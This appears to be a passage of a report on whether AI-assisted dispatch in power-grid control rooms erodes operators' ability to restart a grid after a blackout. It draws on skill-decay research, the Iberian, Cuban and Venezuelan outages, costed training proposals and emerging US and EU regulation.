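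NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations covers trust, over-reliance and training, but grid companies don't have to act on it because it isn't a reliability standard. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since published principles for using AI in industrial control systems, starting with understanding AI and considering where to use it. *CISA’s AI Guidance to Power Plants* (Wills, July 2026) explains these principles to power plant owners. State regulators have also begun to look at the subject. New York's audit of utilities' AI use lists "growing dependency" as a risk, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

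When ERCOT lists staff training as a barrier, it means that too few employees know how to build and use machine-learning models. This is different from training operators to run the grid without AI. Becoming expert at questioning an AI adviser is valuable, but operators still need practice at running the grid with the adviser switched off.

Choi and colleagues also propose certifying the software. An AI system might have to pass NERC's exam for human operators, plus tests on particular tasks such as predicting the effect of a line failure. These tests would assess the software's knowledge, but not whether the person working beside it could still do the job.

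### The case for more automation

The best argument for automation comes from the blackout in Spain and Portugal. The whole peninsula collapsed about 30 seconds after the first wind and solar plants were lost, and staff had to connect reactors by hand. Even an operator who understood the problem immediately would have had to choose the right reactors at several substations and switch them in before the next plants tripped. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that the expert panel wants automation to replace such manual intervention.

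An automatic scheme is fairly simple. A device at the substation measures the voltage, and if it stays above a set level for a second or two, the device connects a reactor. The voltage then drops by roughly

ΔV/V ≈ Q / (S_sc + Q)

where Q is the reactive power the reactor absorbs and S_sc is again the short-circuit strength. For a 150-MVAr reactor where S_sc is 5,000 MVA, the drop is about 3 percent, or 12 kilovolts on a 400-kilovolt grid. If the device connects the reactor at 420 kilovolts, the voltage falls to about 408. The device must therefore wait for a level well below 408 before it disconnects the reactor, or it would switch back and forth endlessly.

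Demand can now change as suddenly as supply. In May 2026 NERC issued its highest level of alert about data centres and other large computing loads, and published a voluntary guideline on them. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that in some events, more than 1,000 megawatts of computing load dropped off the North American grid within seconds. That disturbs the grid about as much as losing a large power plant, but raises the frequency instead of lowering it. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) notes that these events leave operators little or no time to respond.

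When automation prevents a blackout, no ventilators lose power and nobody has to restart the grid. This is a serious argument against keeping tasks manual so that operators stay in practice. Leaving shunt reactors on manual control for that reason would be a terrible mistake if it led to another collapse like the one in April 2025.

But an engineer can write the reactor scheme's rule in a line or two and test it on a simulator. It needs no machine learning, so it doesn't justify handing dispatch to AI. AI could have been more useful in the minutes before the collapse. Operators cut exports to France and connected more lines in southern Spain, which steadied the grid but raised the voltage. They took these steps in the minutes after 12:22, according to heise online. An AI adviser that simulated each step first might have warned them about the voltage and suggested connecting reactors at the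 same time. This is speculative, since nobody has shown that a particular system would have caught the problem, but the operators had several minutes to use such a warning.

Automatic voltage control also adds a new task to a restart, because operators would have to turn it off or change its settings before energising a substation. The imaginary island from earlier has a short-circuit strength of only 500 MVA, so connecting the same 150-MVAr reactor there would cut the voltage by about 23 percent, enough to stall motors and perhaps trip the only generator. Operators would therefore need to know that the automatic scheme was there and what it would do on a weak grid.

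### Which daily tasks also prepare people for a restart

Some of the work AI takes over does not matter for a restart. The table compares what software could do in 2025 and 2026 with what operators need after a blackout.

| Daily task | What software did or people proposed in 2025–2026 | Use of the same skill in a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand | ERCOT's tools forecast large flexible customers | Estimating the size of a block before connecting it |
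| Reading alarms | Qihang flags unusual readings, and the US alarm tool suggests causes | Telling real damage from false readings |
| Writing switching orders | Qihang drafts them, and Xinchang's agent switched lines itself | Clearing a path and energising it in the right order |
| Adjusting voltage | Iberian panel asked for automatic control | Energising long lines without damaging equipment |
| Telephoning plants and crews | Qihang makes calls and follows them up | Giving clear instructions when screens are blank |
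| Choosing the cheapest plants | Conventional software already did this | Very little |

Reading alarms is probably the current use of AI closest to the work of a restart. The American alarm tool starts with substations that have stopped sending data, a problem operators also face when a restart begins. Software that sorts the alarms first could spare operators much tedious work, but it could also remove some of the practice they get on ordinary shifts in spotting faulty readings. Kroposki says operators most need help during emergencies, when they would also learn the most.

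Adjusting voltage on a large grid is less useful practice for a restart than it looks. Reactors and lines push the voltage in the same direction there as on an island, but operators who are used to a reactor moving it by 3 percent are poorly prepared for a 23 percent drop on an island. If they no longer did this work daily, they would lose some practical knowledge, but they have to learn the more dangerous part in the training simulator anyway.

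A dispatcher who makes a routine call to ask a hydro plant to stop a unit may hear that the river is low or that a gate is sticking. If an agent sends the command instead, as in Xinchang, that conversation may never happen. The dispatcher might then speak to the plant's night staff for the first time during a blackout, when they need to understand each other quickly.

The writer of a switching order works step by step and has to picture what each breaker will connect before going on to the next. Planned maintenance gives operators regular practice at this on a live grid. If Qihang drafts the order, the dispatcher who checks it still reads every step but no longer has to work out which comes next.

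## Whether automation would erode the skill

An operator who checks switching orders for ten years without writing any may struggle to write one during a blackout. The argument that AI would erode the skill of restarting a grid generalises from cases like this. On this view, daily work maintains skills needed for a restart, AI would take over that work, and rehearsal would not make up for the loss, so operators would be less capable when the software fails.

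A rough formula shows how the steps depend on each other:

loss of skill = w × a × (1 − r)

Suppose operators owe 40 percent of a skill to daily work, AI takes over 50 percent of that work, and rehearsal restores 25 percent of the skill lost as a result. Operators would then lose 15 percent of the skill overall. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument that automation erodes the skill depends on all three. Operators would lose very little if daily work contributed almost nothing to the skill, if AI took over almost none of that work, or if rehearsal restored nearly all of the loss.

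For now a is small, because most grid companies use AI mainly for forecasting and advice. The other two shares are harder to estimate. No published study seems to have compared how well control-room operators restart a grid before and after their company automated its dispatch. The best evidence comes from pilots, doctors and students, whose work only partly resembles a restart.

### An argument from 1983

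The classic statement of this worry is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about factories that run continuous processes, such as chemical plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that they couldn't work out how to automate. One of those tasks is taking over when the automation fails. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has had less practice.

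Timing is one of the skills that suffer when operators lack practice. Suppose the imaginary 200-MVA island is 10 megawatts short and its frequency has settled 0.125 hertz low. A practised operator asks a steam plant for 10 more megawatts and waits, knowing that the boiler needs a couple of minutes. An operator who is out of practice sees no change after one minute and asks for another 10. Both increases arrive, and the island's frequency ends up 0.125 hertz too high. The operator may then wonder whether the plant is faulty or the instruction was wrong, which distracts them from other problems.

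Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge argues that people come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result. They retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. The people who ran the first automated plants still had the skill they had gained from running them by hand, but their successors would not have it.

An AI adviser could also erode the skill, even if the operator still makes every decision. Bainbridge thought that people who follow a computer's instructions react more slowly than people who have worked out the sequence themselves, and that they get no practice in working it out.

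In one anecdote from the paper, however, managers at an automated plant had to be present on the night shift because operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Some operators will evidently practise manual control if they can, although a grid company could hardly let them switch to it whenever they liked.

Bainbridge's 1983 paper draws on a few earlier studies and reports no new measurements, so it is more useful as a source of ideas to test than as proof. Grid companies have automated a great deal since then, yet Spain's operators restored power to every transmission substation within sixteen hours in 2025. Nobody knows whether operators with more manual experience would have done it faster.

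### How quickly unused skills fade

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles. In most of the experiments, researchers trained people to do a task, tested them, let them go without practice for a time and tested them again. The change in each case is

d = (later score − score after training) / standard deviation

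where the standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. If d is −1, the average person has fallen to about the level of someone who ranked 84th out of 100 at the end of training. Across all the tasks, the average was −0.95.

| Task or test | Average change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Physical task | −0.75 |
| Thinking task | −1.15 |
| Fixed sequence of steps | −0.71 |
| Continuous control or problem solving | −1.04 |
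| Score depends on speed | −0.32 |
| Score depends on accuracy | −1.00 |
| Test conditions similar to training | −0.94 |
| Test conditions different from training | −2.07 |

Most of these comparisons are unfavorable for a restart, because much of the work is thinking, accuracy matters more than speed, and a control room with blank screens is unlike the room where operators trained. Operators should retain the skill of following a prepared switching order better than the skill of deciding what to do when the order no longer fits. The rows overlap, so their figures can't be added together, and the figure for different test conditions is based on only four results.

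The data also come mostly from laboratories, and about half cover gaps of a week or less. Only three results cover gaps of more than a year. Arthur and colleagues report a loss of about 1.3 to 1.4 standard deviations for those, which is worrying, but three results are too few to conclude much about an operator whose last drill was two years ago.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a newer and much larger meta-analysis, combines 1,344 results from 457 reports on procedures that involve some physical movement. People who stopped practising lost half their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months and half their gains in speed after about 13. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.08 standard deviations a month, which would be nearly one standard deviation between annual drills. A field crew might therefore still work quickly while making more mistakes, which in a substation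 are worse than delays.

Research closer to ordinary jobs finds a smaller loss. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results, puts the average loss at 0.38 standard deviations, with no clear link to the length of the gap. This may be because employees keep using parts of what they learned. If so, the result supports the first step of the argument, since an operator who writes switching orders every week gets some practice for a restart between drills. But the studies differ in many other ways, including what people learned and how researchers tested them.

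### Pilots who could still fly but lost their place

Airline pilots have worked with heavy automation for decades. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 of them in NASA's Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown for nearly 18,000 hours on average, about three quarters of that in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and steers it along a programmed route. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and counted the pilots' errors.

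The pilots handled the aircraft fairly well. While descending towards the airport with only the basic instruments, they went off course on 1 of 48 assignments. They strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 7 of 48, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot. Only two of the 16 pilots said they practised flying this way at least sometimes.

Navigating without the computer was much harder for the pilots. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which they should have given up the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot got through the exercise without a significant navigation error. Nearly all could still operate the old radio equipment, but they went wrong because they didn't keep checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what had to happen next.

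The researchers also gave each pilot a faulty altimeter and turned off the system that would have warned about it. Every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but five didn't compare the reading with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. A grid operator could make a similar mistake by trusting one voltage reading without checking the meter at the other end of the line.

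These results suggest that AI would harm judgment more than the physical side of switching. They don't prove that automation caused the errors, because Casner and colleagues had no scores from before the pilots used it. Some of the pilots may never have been very good at navigating by radio, although all 16 said they had trained in it thoroughly.

Attention may have made a difference. About every two minutes, a researcher asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for about 30 percent of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues think pilots may keep the skill if they follow along while the computer navigates. It's also possible that some pilots are better at both paying attention and navigating. If following along works, an operator who predicts what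 AI-assisted dispatch will do next should lose less skill than one who waits for an alarm.

### What happened when doctors worked without AI

The most direct evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction.

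In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. A decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change.

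Doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience seem unlikely to lose a skill in three months. They may instead have lost a habit, such as searching every fold of the bowel when no marker appears on the screen. Another possible explanation is workload, since busier doctors might find less whether or not they had used AI. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who pointed out that the number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods.

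In a letter about the study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that when software reliably does one part of the examination, doctors may shift their effort to other parts. They argue that this becomes dangerous only if the hospital fails to preserve what people need to work without the software. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

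A later study with a stronger design, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), reached a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

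| Doctors | Found a growth before AI | Found one without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced, Norway | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced, Norway | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant, and the inexperienced doctors' apparent gain almost disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients. The trial still doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the low end of the margin of error is a detection rate of about 23 percent, nearly as bad as the Polish result. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest growths, which a less careful search might be most likely to miss.

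*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study of 4,712 patients, also found no decline in detection during examinations without AI. The hospital had installed the software in only half of its examination rooms. This may have protected the doctors' skill by keeping them in practice, but the Polish doctors also had regular days without AI. An AI adviser that is always on would give control-room operators less practice working unaided than either arrangement did.

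Together, the three studies make a large, rapid loss of skill look less likely than the Polish study did alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the evidence of harm can't show how large or lasting the harm is. The Polish study is the only one on skill loss among the review's nine main sources, so even this cautious conclusion may overstate the case for deskilling.

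For a hospital, some loss of skill might be acceptable. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points while it was running. If the software works on 99 days out of 100, patients gain on average even if doctors do 6 points worse on the day it doesn't. An average gain is much less reassuring for a grid company, because the day its operators have to work without software may be the day the whole country has no power.

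### Leaning on software that is still running

Skill decay differs from over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice from software that is still running. Even a highly skilled operator can over-rely on a tool, especially when tired. Sánchez describes experiments in which people reading medical images did much worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In another experiment, wrong advice misled doctors even though they had been trained in how AI works.

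Skill decay is probably the greater danger in the early hours of a restart, because the dispatch software may not be running. Over-reliance on automation matters more if a restoration planner is available. A practised operator may spot a plan based on a false reading, but only by checking the plan against other evidence before following it.

People can also underuse good advice. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74, while the model alone scored 92. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the result suggests that giving an operator a capable planner doesn't guarantee a better restart.

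### The objection that drills already carry the skill

Operators almost never restart a grid or run an island, so they have to learn how in the few hours a year they spend in restoration classes and drills. Using AI on ordinary shifts would therefore take away almost none of their restoration practice.

This objection seems right for the skills used only with islands. If daily work supplies 5 percent of the ability to join two islands, and the other invented figures stay the same, AI would remove about 2 percent of that ability. A company worried about this skill would protect it far better by adding a drill than by banning an AI adviser.

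The objection also means that a rare and important skill depends heavily on rehearsal, so it matters how well rehearsal works. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, tested this with 240 engineering students and a simulated waste-water plant. The students learned to start the plant in 13 steps, within three or four minutes, while watching the level in a tank. In a second version they also had to choose four further steps based on a heater's temperature, and in a third they had to run another sequence at the same time.

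The students trained for two hours. A week later, some spent about half an hour refreshing the procedure by practising it, taking a test on it or going through it in their minds and on paper, while the rest had no refresher. The following week, everyone had to start the plant unaided. The students who had refreshed their skills made fewer mistakes, and hands-on practice helped most. This held for all three versions of the task.

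Similar training has worked with people from industry. In *What should I do now?* (Vogel, Conein and colleagues, 2025), 24 trainee chemical technicians rehearsed emergencies in virtual reality and then made fewer errors and responded faster. Even watching a video can restore a skill, though less experienced staff gain more from practical exercises, according to Ruhr University Bochum's (2022) summary of a review of high-risk industries.

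Rehearsal can therefore replace much of the lost practice when people need to remember a procedure. But Frank and Kluge tested their students only two weeks after the first lesson, so their results can't show whether a yearly drill is enough.

The evidence is less encouraging for problems that people haven't met before. Seven of the 16 pilots in the simulator study said their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the faulty instruments no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers a few familiar failures and doesn't carry over to new ones. With so few pilots, this comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit.

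Restoration drills could have the same weakness if organisers keep reusing the same scripted events. Bainbridge saw a deeper problem, that nobody can simulate a fault nobody has thought of. Trainers can still teach general strategies and surprise trainees with faults they haven't been told about. Drilling operators only in following the plan prepares them poorly for situations where the plan fails.

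### What daily work supplies

An operator can't learn the current state of the grid from a drill. When the Iberian grid collapsed, the restart depended partly on which plants had been running and were still hot, how much water the reservoirs held, and which lines were out for maintenance, like the one near Badajoz. An operator who had spent the morning directing plants would have known much of this already, but one who had watched software direct them might have had to look it up on screens that no longer worked.

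Bainbridge noticed that people who controlled plants by hand often came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. They needed that time to build a mental picture of it that included predictions and plans as well as readings. Operators don't get that time after a sudden blackout. If AI had been running the grid, even a very experienced operator could lack that picture, because they would not have been following events beforehand, and this could happen on the first day the software takes over.

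Operators also learn whose estimates to trust. When a plant's shift leader promises power in ten minutes, an operator who has phoned that plant every week knows whether to expect it in ten minutes or forty, and can plan when to reconnect the next block of customers. Drills give some of this experience, but only some organisers invite plant staff, and those who take part may sound much calmer than they would in a real blackout with a turbine that won't start.

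Operators also see many faulty readings in their daily work. If they owe 80 percent of their ability to spot one to ordinary shifts, the earlier calculation gives a loss of 30 percent instead of 2 percent. The real shares could be quite different, but a single answer for "the skill of restarting a grid" would mislead because the losses can vary so much between skills. AI-assisted dispatch is a much greater threat to the general skills that operators practice in daily work and use in a restart than to the special skills they learn in the training simulator.

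How much automation threatens operators' skills depends on how they use the time it saves. An operator who no longer has to sort a thousand routine alarms might investigate the three unusual ones and get better at diagnosing them. But the company might instead use the time saved to have that operator watch a second region, leaving less time for such investigation.

### How AI could improve rehearsal

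A large drill needs people to play plant operators, field crews and neighbouring companies. A language model could play many of those parts. It could answer the phone as a plant operator whose pump has tripped, or as a crew member who has gone to the wrong substation. Software could also vary the cold load surge, the weather and the failed equipment in each drill, so operators couldn't rely on remembering last year's answers.

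If AI frees time for more drills, the extra practice could easily outweigh a modest loss of skill from automation. Suppose an operator works 150 twelve-hour shifts a year and AI saves half an hour on each, or 75 hours in total. If the company used a fifth of that time for restoration exercises, each operator would get 15 extra hours, raising the 10 hours a year in the earlier example to 25.

These exercises would still depend on the simulator's model of the grid. If that model omits transformer inrush, even varied scenarios will all omit it. A language model playing a plant operator might also invent a fault that couldn't happen, or describe a real one wrongly, and a trainee might remember the mistake. Someone who knows the equipment would have to check the scenarios.

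The company would also have to choose to use the time this way. Automation usually has to pay for itself, and saving half an hour on every shift is an obvious reason to employ fewer people.

### Cuba and Venezuela

Cuba and Venezuela have both had extensive experience of grid failure. Neither case involves AI, but both are relevant to whether automation would erode operators' skill, because Cuba's operators got a great deal of real practice, while Venezuela had lost many of its experienced staff.

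Cuba's national grid collapsed completely at least five times between October 2024 and September 2025. The staff restarted it by building islands around small engines, gas plants and floating power stations, then using those islands to start the large steam plants. In October 2024 the grid collapsed again several times during the restart, and most customers waited about four days for power. After the September 2025 collapse, the staff reconnected the grid in about a day.

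Practice may well explain part of the difference. Cuban operators' daily work was also unusually relevant, because a severe electricity shortage forced them to disconnect and reconnect whole districts every day. But the restarts didn't get steadily faster. The December 2024 restart took about a day, and the March 2025 restart took about two. A hurricane also struck eastern Cuba during the October restart, and each collapse left operators with a different set of plants and a different amount of fuel.

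Cuba does show that practice can't make up for old steam plants or a lack of fuel. An operator might judge the size of a block of load perfectly and still lose the electrical island because a worn-out boiler fails ten minutes later.

Venezuela's grid collapsed on 7 March 2019 after a fault on the lines that carry power from the Guri hydroelectric plant, which supplied most of the country's electricity. The first attempts to restore the grid failed, and many people had no reliable supply for about a week. Many engineers and technicians had already left the state electricity company or the country as hyperinflation destroyed the value of wages. Former managers and union officials blamed the slow recovery partly on the loss of these workers.

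That explanation is plausible, because someone who had restarted Guri before would have known things that no manual contained. But experienced staff would have struggled too, because the power then had to travel hundreds of kilometres on 765-kilovolt lines, which are very hard to energise when little load is connected. Gas and oil plants near the cities could have powered separate islands of the grid, but many were out of service for lack of maintenance or fuel.

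To separate the effects of operator skill from those of equipment, investigators would need to know why each attempt failed. A failure after an operator connected too large a block of load to a healthy island would suggest poor judgment, while a plant tripping under steady load would suggest an equipment fault. Neither country has published records detailed enough to distinguish these causes for every attempt.

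### Retirements and new staff

Utilities also lose skills when employees retire, with or without AI. In 2017 the US Department of Energy estimated that about a quarter of employees at electric and gas utilities would be ready to retire within five years. The estimate covers all jobs, so it doesn't show how many control-room operators left. But the profession is small. Choi and colleagues count about 140 transmission control centres in the United States, including backups, so a few departures can make a difference to one control room.

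Suppose operators work for 25 years and a company's staff are evenly spread through their careers, so the company replaces 4 percent of them each year. Of the people on shift when Hurricane Gustav left part of Louisiana running as an island in 2008, about 28 percent would still be working 18 years later. The rest would have left, and the company would have lost their 33 hours of experience unless somebody had written it down or taught it to newcomers.

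AI could make this loss worse without anyone noticing for years. When a company first installs an AI adviser, all its operators have run the grid without one. A test three years later might find them almost as capable as before. After ten years, by the same arithmetic, 40 percent of the staff would never have worked an ordinary shift without the adviser. Bainbridge had this handover between generations in mind. The colonoscopy studies can't test it, because every doctor in them had performed at least 100 examinations before joining.

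A loss of skill caused by retirements could also be blamed on AI. If a company loses ten veterans in the year it automates its dispatch, its drills may go badly for that reason alone. A shortage of staff may even be why it bought the software. A fair study would test the same operators on comparable simulated blackouts before and after the change, and compare them with a similar group whose control room hadn't changed. New recruits would need a separate comparison with people who joined before the software was installed.

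Such a study wouldn't need to be very large. By a standard statistical calculation, testing 34 operators twice would usually be enough to detect an average change half as large as the spread in their individual changes. A comparison group would require more operators, but several grid companies together could supply enough, and they already own the simulators.

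## Ways to keep people able to restart a grid

A grid company can protect its operators' skill without waiting for such a study. The table gives the estimated cost of seven proposals for an imaginary company with 40 control-room operators and its own training simulator. Staff time costs $100 an hour, including cover for operators who are away training. The figures are invented, but the differences between them are large enough to be informative.

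| Proposal | What the company pays for | Rough cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Drills with AI and SCADA off | One extra eight-hour day for each operator | $32,000 |
| Shifts run by hand | Four hours a week without AI, raising the cost of power by 0.5% | $1 million |
| AI-generated scenarios | Four hours of expert checking for each of 24 scenarios | $10,000 |
| Operator plans first | Two minutes on each of five decisions a shift | $100,000 |
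| Printed plans and separate phones | Service for 100 satellite phones, after $150,000 to buy them | $60,000 |
| Larger field crews | Two days' training for 30 maintenance staff | $48,000 |
| Measured tests of skill | Five two-hour scenarios for each operator, with an assessor | $80,000 |

### Drills with the AI and SCADA switched off

In these drills the instructor takes tools away in stages, first the AI adviser, then the programs that estimate power flows, then the live display, until the operators have only telephones and a paper diagram. FERC's 2017 study recommended including the loss of SCADA in restoration training. A few companies found gaps this way, which is good evidence that such drills improve plans, but nobody seems to have measured how much they improve operators' skills.

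A drill like this can make operators seem better prepared than they are if the colleagues playing field crews answer every call at once and read every meter correctly. It also prepares operators only for working with the AI adviser off, but in a real restart the adviser might still be running on false readings. A careful organiser would leave the adviser on for part of the day and give it a wrong breaker position, so that operators have to notice the bad advice themselves.

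### Shifts run by hand

Bainbridge suggested in 1983 that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or else practice on a simulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration has similarly encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly manually when conditions allow. Controlling a real grid by hand would also help operators maintain their knowledge of the plants and the people who run them, which they can't learn from a simulator.

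The colonoscopy studies had conflicting results on whether regular work without AI protects a skill, and none of them shows how often a control room would need to switch off its software.

The $1 million in the table assumes a grid whose electricity costs $1 million an hour, and AI dispatch that saves half a percent of that. With five operators on shift, each hour of practice costs about $1,000 per operator, ten times as much as an hour on the simulator. The company could avoid most of this cost by leaving on the software that picks the cheapest plants, because doing that job by hand teaches very little about a restart. Operators would practice by sorting the alarms, writing the switching orders and telephoning the plants themselves. Automatic voltage control should also stay on, since a mistake made controlling voltage by hand would affect real customers.

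Managers would probably schedule manual shifts for quiet days, when operators would learn the least, and even a busy day would give them no practice with islands.

### AI-generated scenarios on the simulator

If a simulator can fail 30 pieces of equipment, there are 4,060 possible combinations of three failures. An organiser who writes two drills a year will use almost none of them. Software could draft hundreds of scenarios and run a restoration planner on each to check that a solution exists. Someone who knows the network would then throw out the implausible ones.

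NERC's restoration standards don't require AI-generated scenarios, and no published trial seems to have compared them with human-written ones. The argument for using them is based on pilots whose training in puzzling instrument readings didn't help them with a new fault. More varied training might have helped, but that is a guess.

A company should be wary of using the same AI model to write its drills and to advise its operators. If the model overlooks a type of fault, that fault could be missing from both the drills and the advice.

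### Operators who plan before they look

One way to keep operators in practice is for the software to hide its plan until the operator has entered the next few steps and a reason for each. It then shows the two plans side by side and marks the differences. An operator might write "start plant B first, because its turbine is cooling", revealing a fact missing from the database.

The main argument for this practice is Bainbridge's warning about people who only follow a computer's instructions. There is also some indirect support from the pilots who kept their minds on the flight. No grid company appears to have adopted the practice, and it would need testing with control-room operators before anyone made it compulsory.

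In a real restart, two minutes can matter. But with a system as slow as Chowdhury and Li's, an operator could write a plan while the computer was still calculating. Faster software would remove that time, and the company might then have operators write plans only for large decisions, such as which plant to start next.

Busy operators may type anything to see the AI's answer. They may also become attached to their own plan and reject a better one, as the doctors with access to GPT-4 may have done.

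### Printed plans and independent voice links

North American grid operators must already keep a copy of the restoration plan in their main and backup control rooms. One proposal would also put printed switching diagrams, telephone numbers and conversion tables in substations and crews' vans, and give staff a voice link that shares no cable or power supply with SCADA. After the Iberian blackout, both the expert panel and the Spanish government's committee called for more resilient communications.

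Keeping paper and telephones available has the most direct evidence of any measure here, because Spanish control centres had trouble reaching their crews on the day of the blackout. These tools don't preserve skill, but a skilled operator may be unable to use that skill without them.

If a grid company has 200 printed switching diagrams and one in five changes each year, 40 will be out of date after a year without reprinting. Voice links can also be less independent than they look, since two telephone companies may run their cables through the same trench. The grid company has to trace the cable routes, then cut power to the main system and see whether the backup still works.

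### Enough people to switch by hand

The earlier estimate for a restart without SCADA was 80 people, working in pairs, for 20 substations. If the company has 50 people, hiring 30 more at $120,000 each would cost $3.6 million a year, and in most years the new staff would have no blackout to deal with. The table assumes the cheaper arrangement from FERC's study, in which maintenance and construction staff read the meters.

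Experience in Ukraine in 2015 and Spain in 2025 supports having more trained people, but neither case shows how many people it would take to restart a grid entirely without SCADA.

Power companies often borrow crews from neighbouring companies after storms. In a regional blackout the neighbours would need their own crews, so a company whose staffing plan counts on them could be short of people on the first evening.

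### Scores in place of attendance

A measured test puts each operator through simulator scenarios they haven't seen. It can record how far the frequency fell, how long the nuclear plants waited for power, and whether the operator acted on a false reading. Repeated testing would go beyond NERC's standards, which require only a single check of each task.

Timing alone would be a poor measure, because accuracy tends to fade faster than speed.

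Pass marks are also less reliable for judging individuals than they seem. Suppose a practised operator keeps the island running in 80 percent of scenarios and an operator who has lost skill does so in 60 percent. If passing requires success in four out of five scenarios, the practised operator fails 26 percent of the time and the less skilled one passes 34 percent of the time. The scores would be more useful for tracking a whole control room over several years than for deciding who keeps a job, and tracking would also give operators less reason to study for the test instead of learning the grid.

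### New York asks what utilities use

Regulators have only begun to ask utilities about AI, and mostly about the software. On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list all their uses of AI within 60 days. Utility Dive reports that they must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) reports that updates are due twice a year and must state each system's model type.

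The order's definition of AI covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" towards goals that people set, so even a restoration planner with no machine learning would seem to count.

*New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports regulators' worry that utilities are becoming dependent on AI. Dependency is a risk because the software may break and because staff may forget how to manage without it. The risks that Utility Dive quotes from the regulators' order all concern breakage or misuse, including hallucinations, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". National Grid, one of the utilities, promised to supply its list and pointed to its policies on customer data, which are unrelated to whether its staff could work without AI.

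The commission could cover skill by also asking, for each system, who would do the task if the system failed and when they last did it. The replies might still leave out the control room that would coordinate a statewide restart, because the order is addressed to utilities, and the state's grid operator, NYISO, answers mainly to federal regulators.

Other states may have different priorities. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026) announces an inquiry into using AI in daily plant operations and distribution systems to improve efficiency and reliability.

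### Europe requires oversight from December 2027

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include safety components used in supplying electricity. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for over-reliance.

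For critical infrastructure, the duty applies from 2 December 2027. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It was postponed partly because technical standards were lacking. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated that month.

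Some control-room AI may escape the duty altogether. The Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, which Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, describe as influential but not strictly binding. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples for electricity:

| Use of AI | High-risk in the draft examples? |
|---|---|
| Finding odd patterns in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes |
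| Finding odd patterns in grid data for a human operator to check | No |
| Warning the control room of a likely outage | No |
| Forecasting demand or grid imbalances | No |

The top two rows could easily describe the same product. A supplier might argue that its advisory tool falls outside the oversight duty because an operator checks its output, even if that operator can no longer tell good output from bad. The final guidelines may close this gap.

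According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, high-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt from this duty unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A private grid company that installed an AI adviser in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting the duty.

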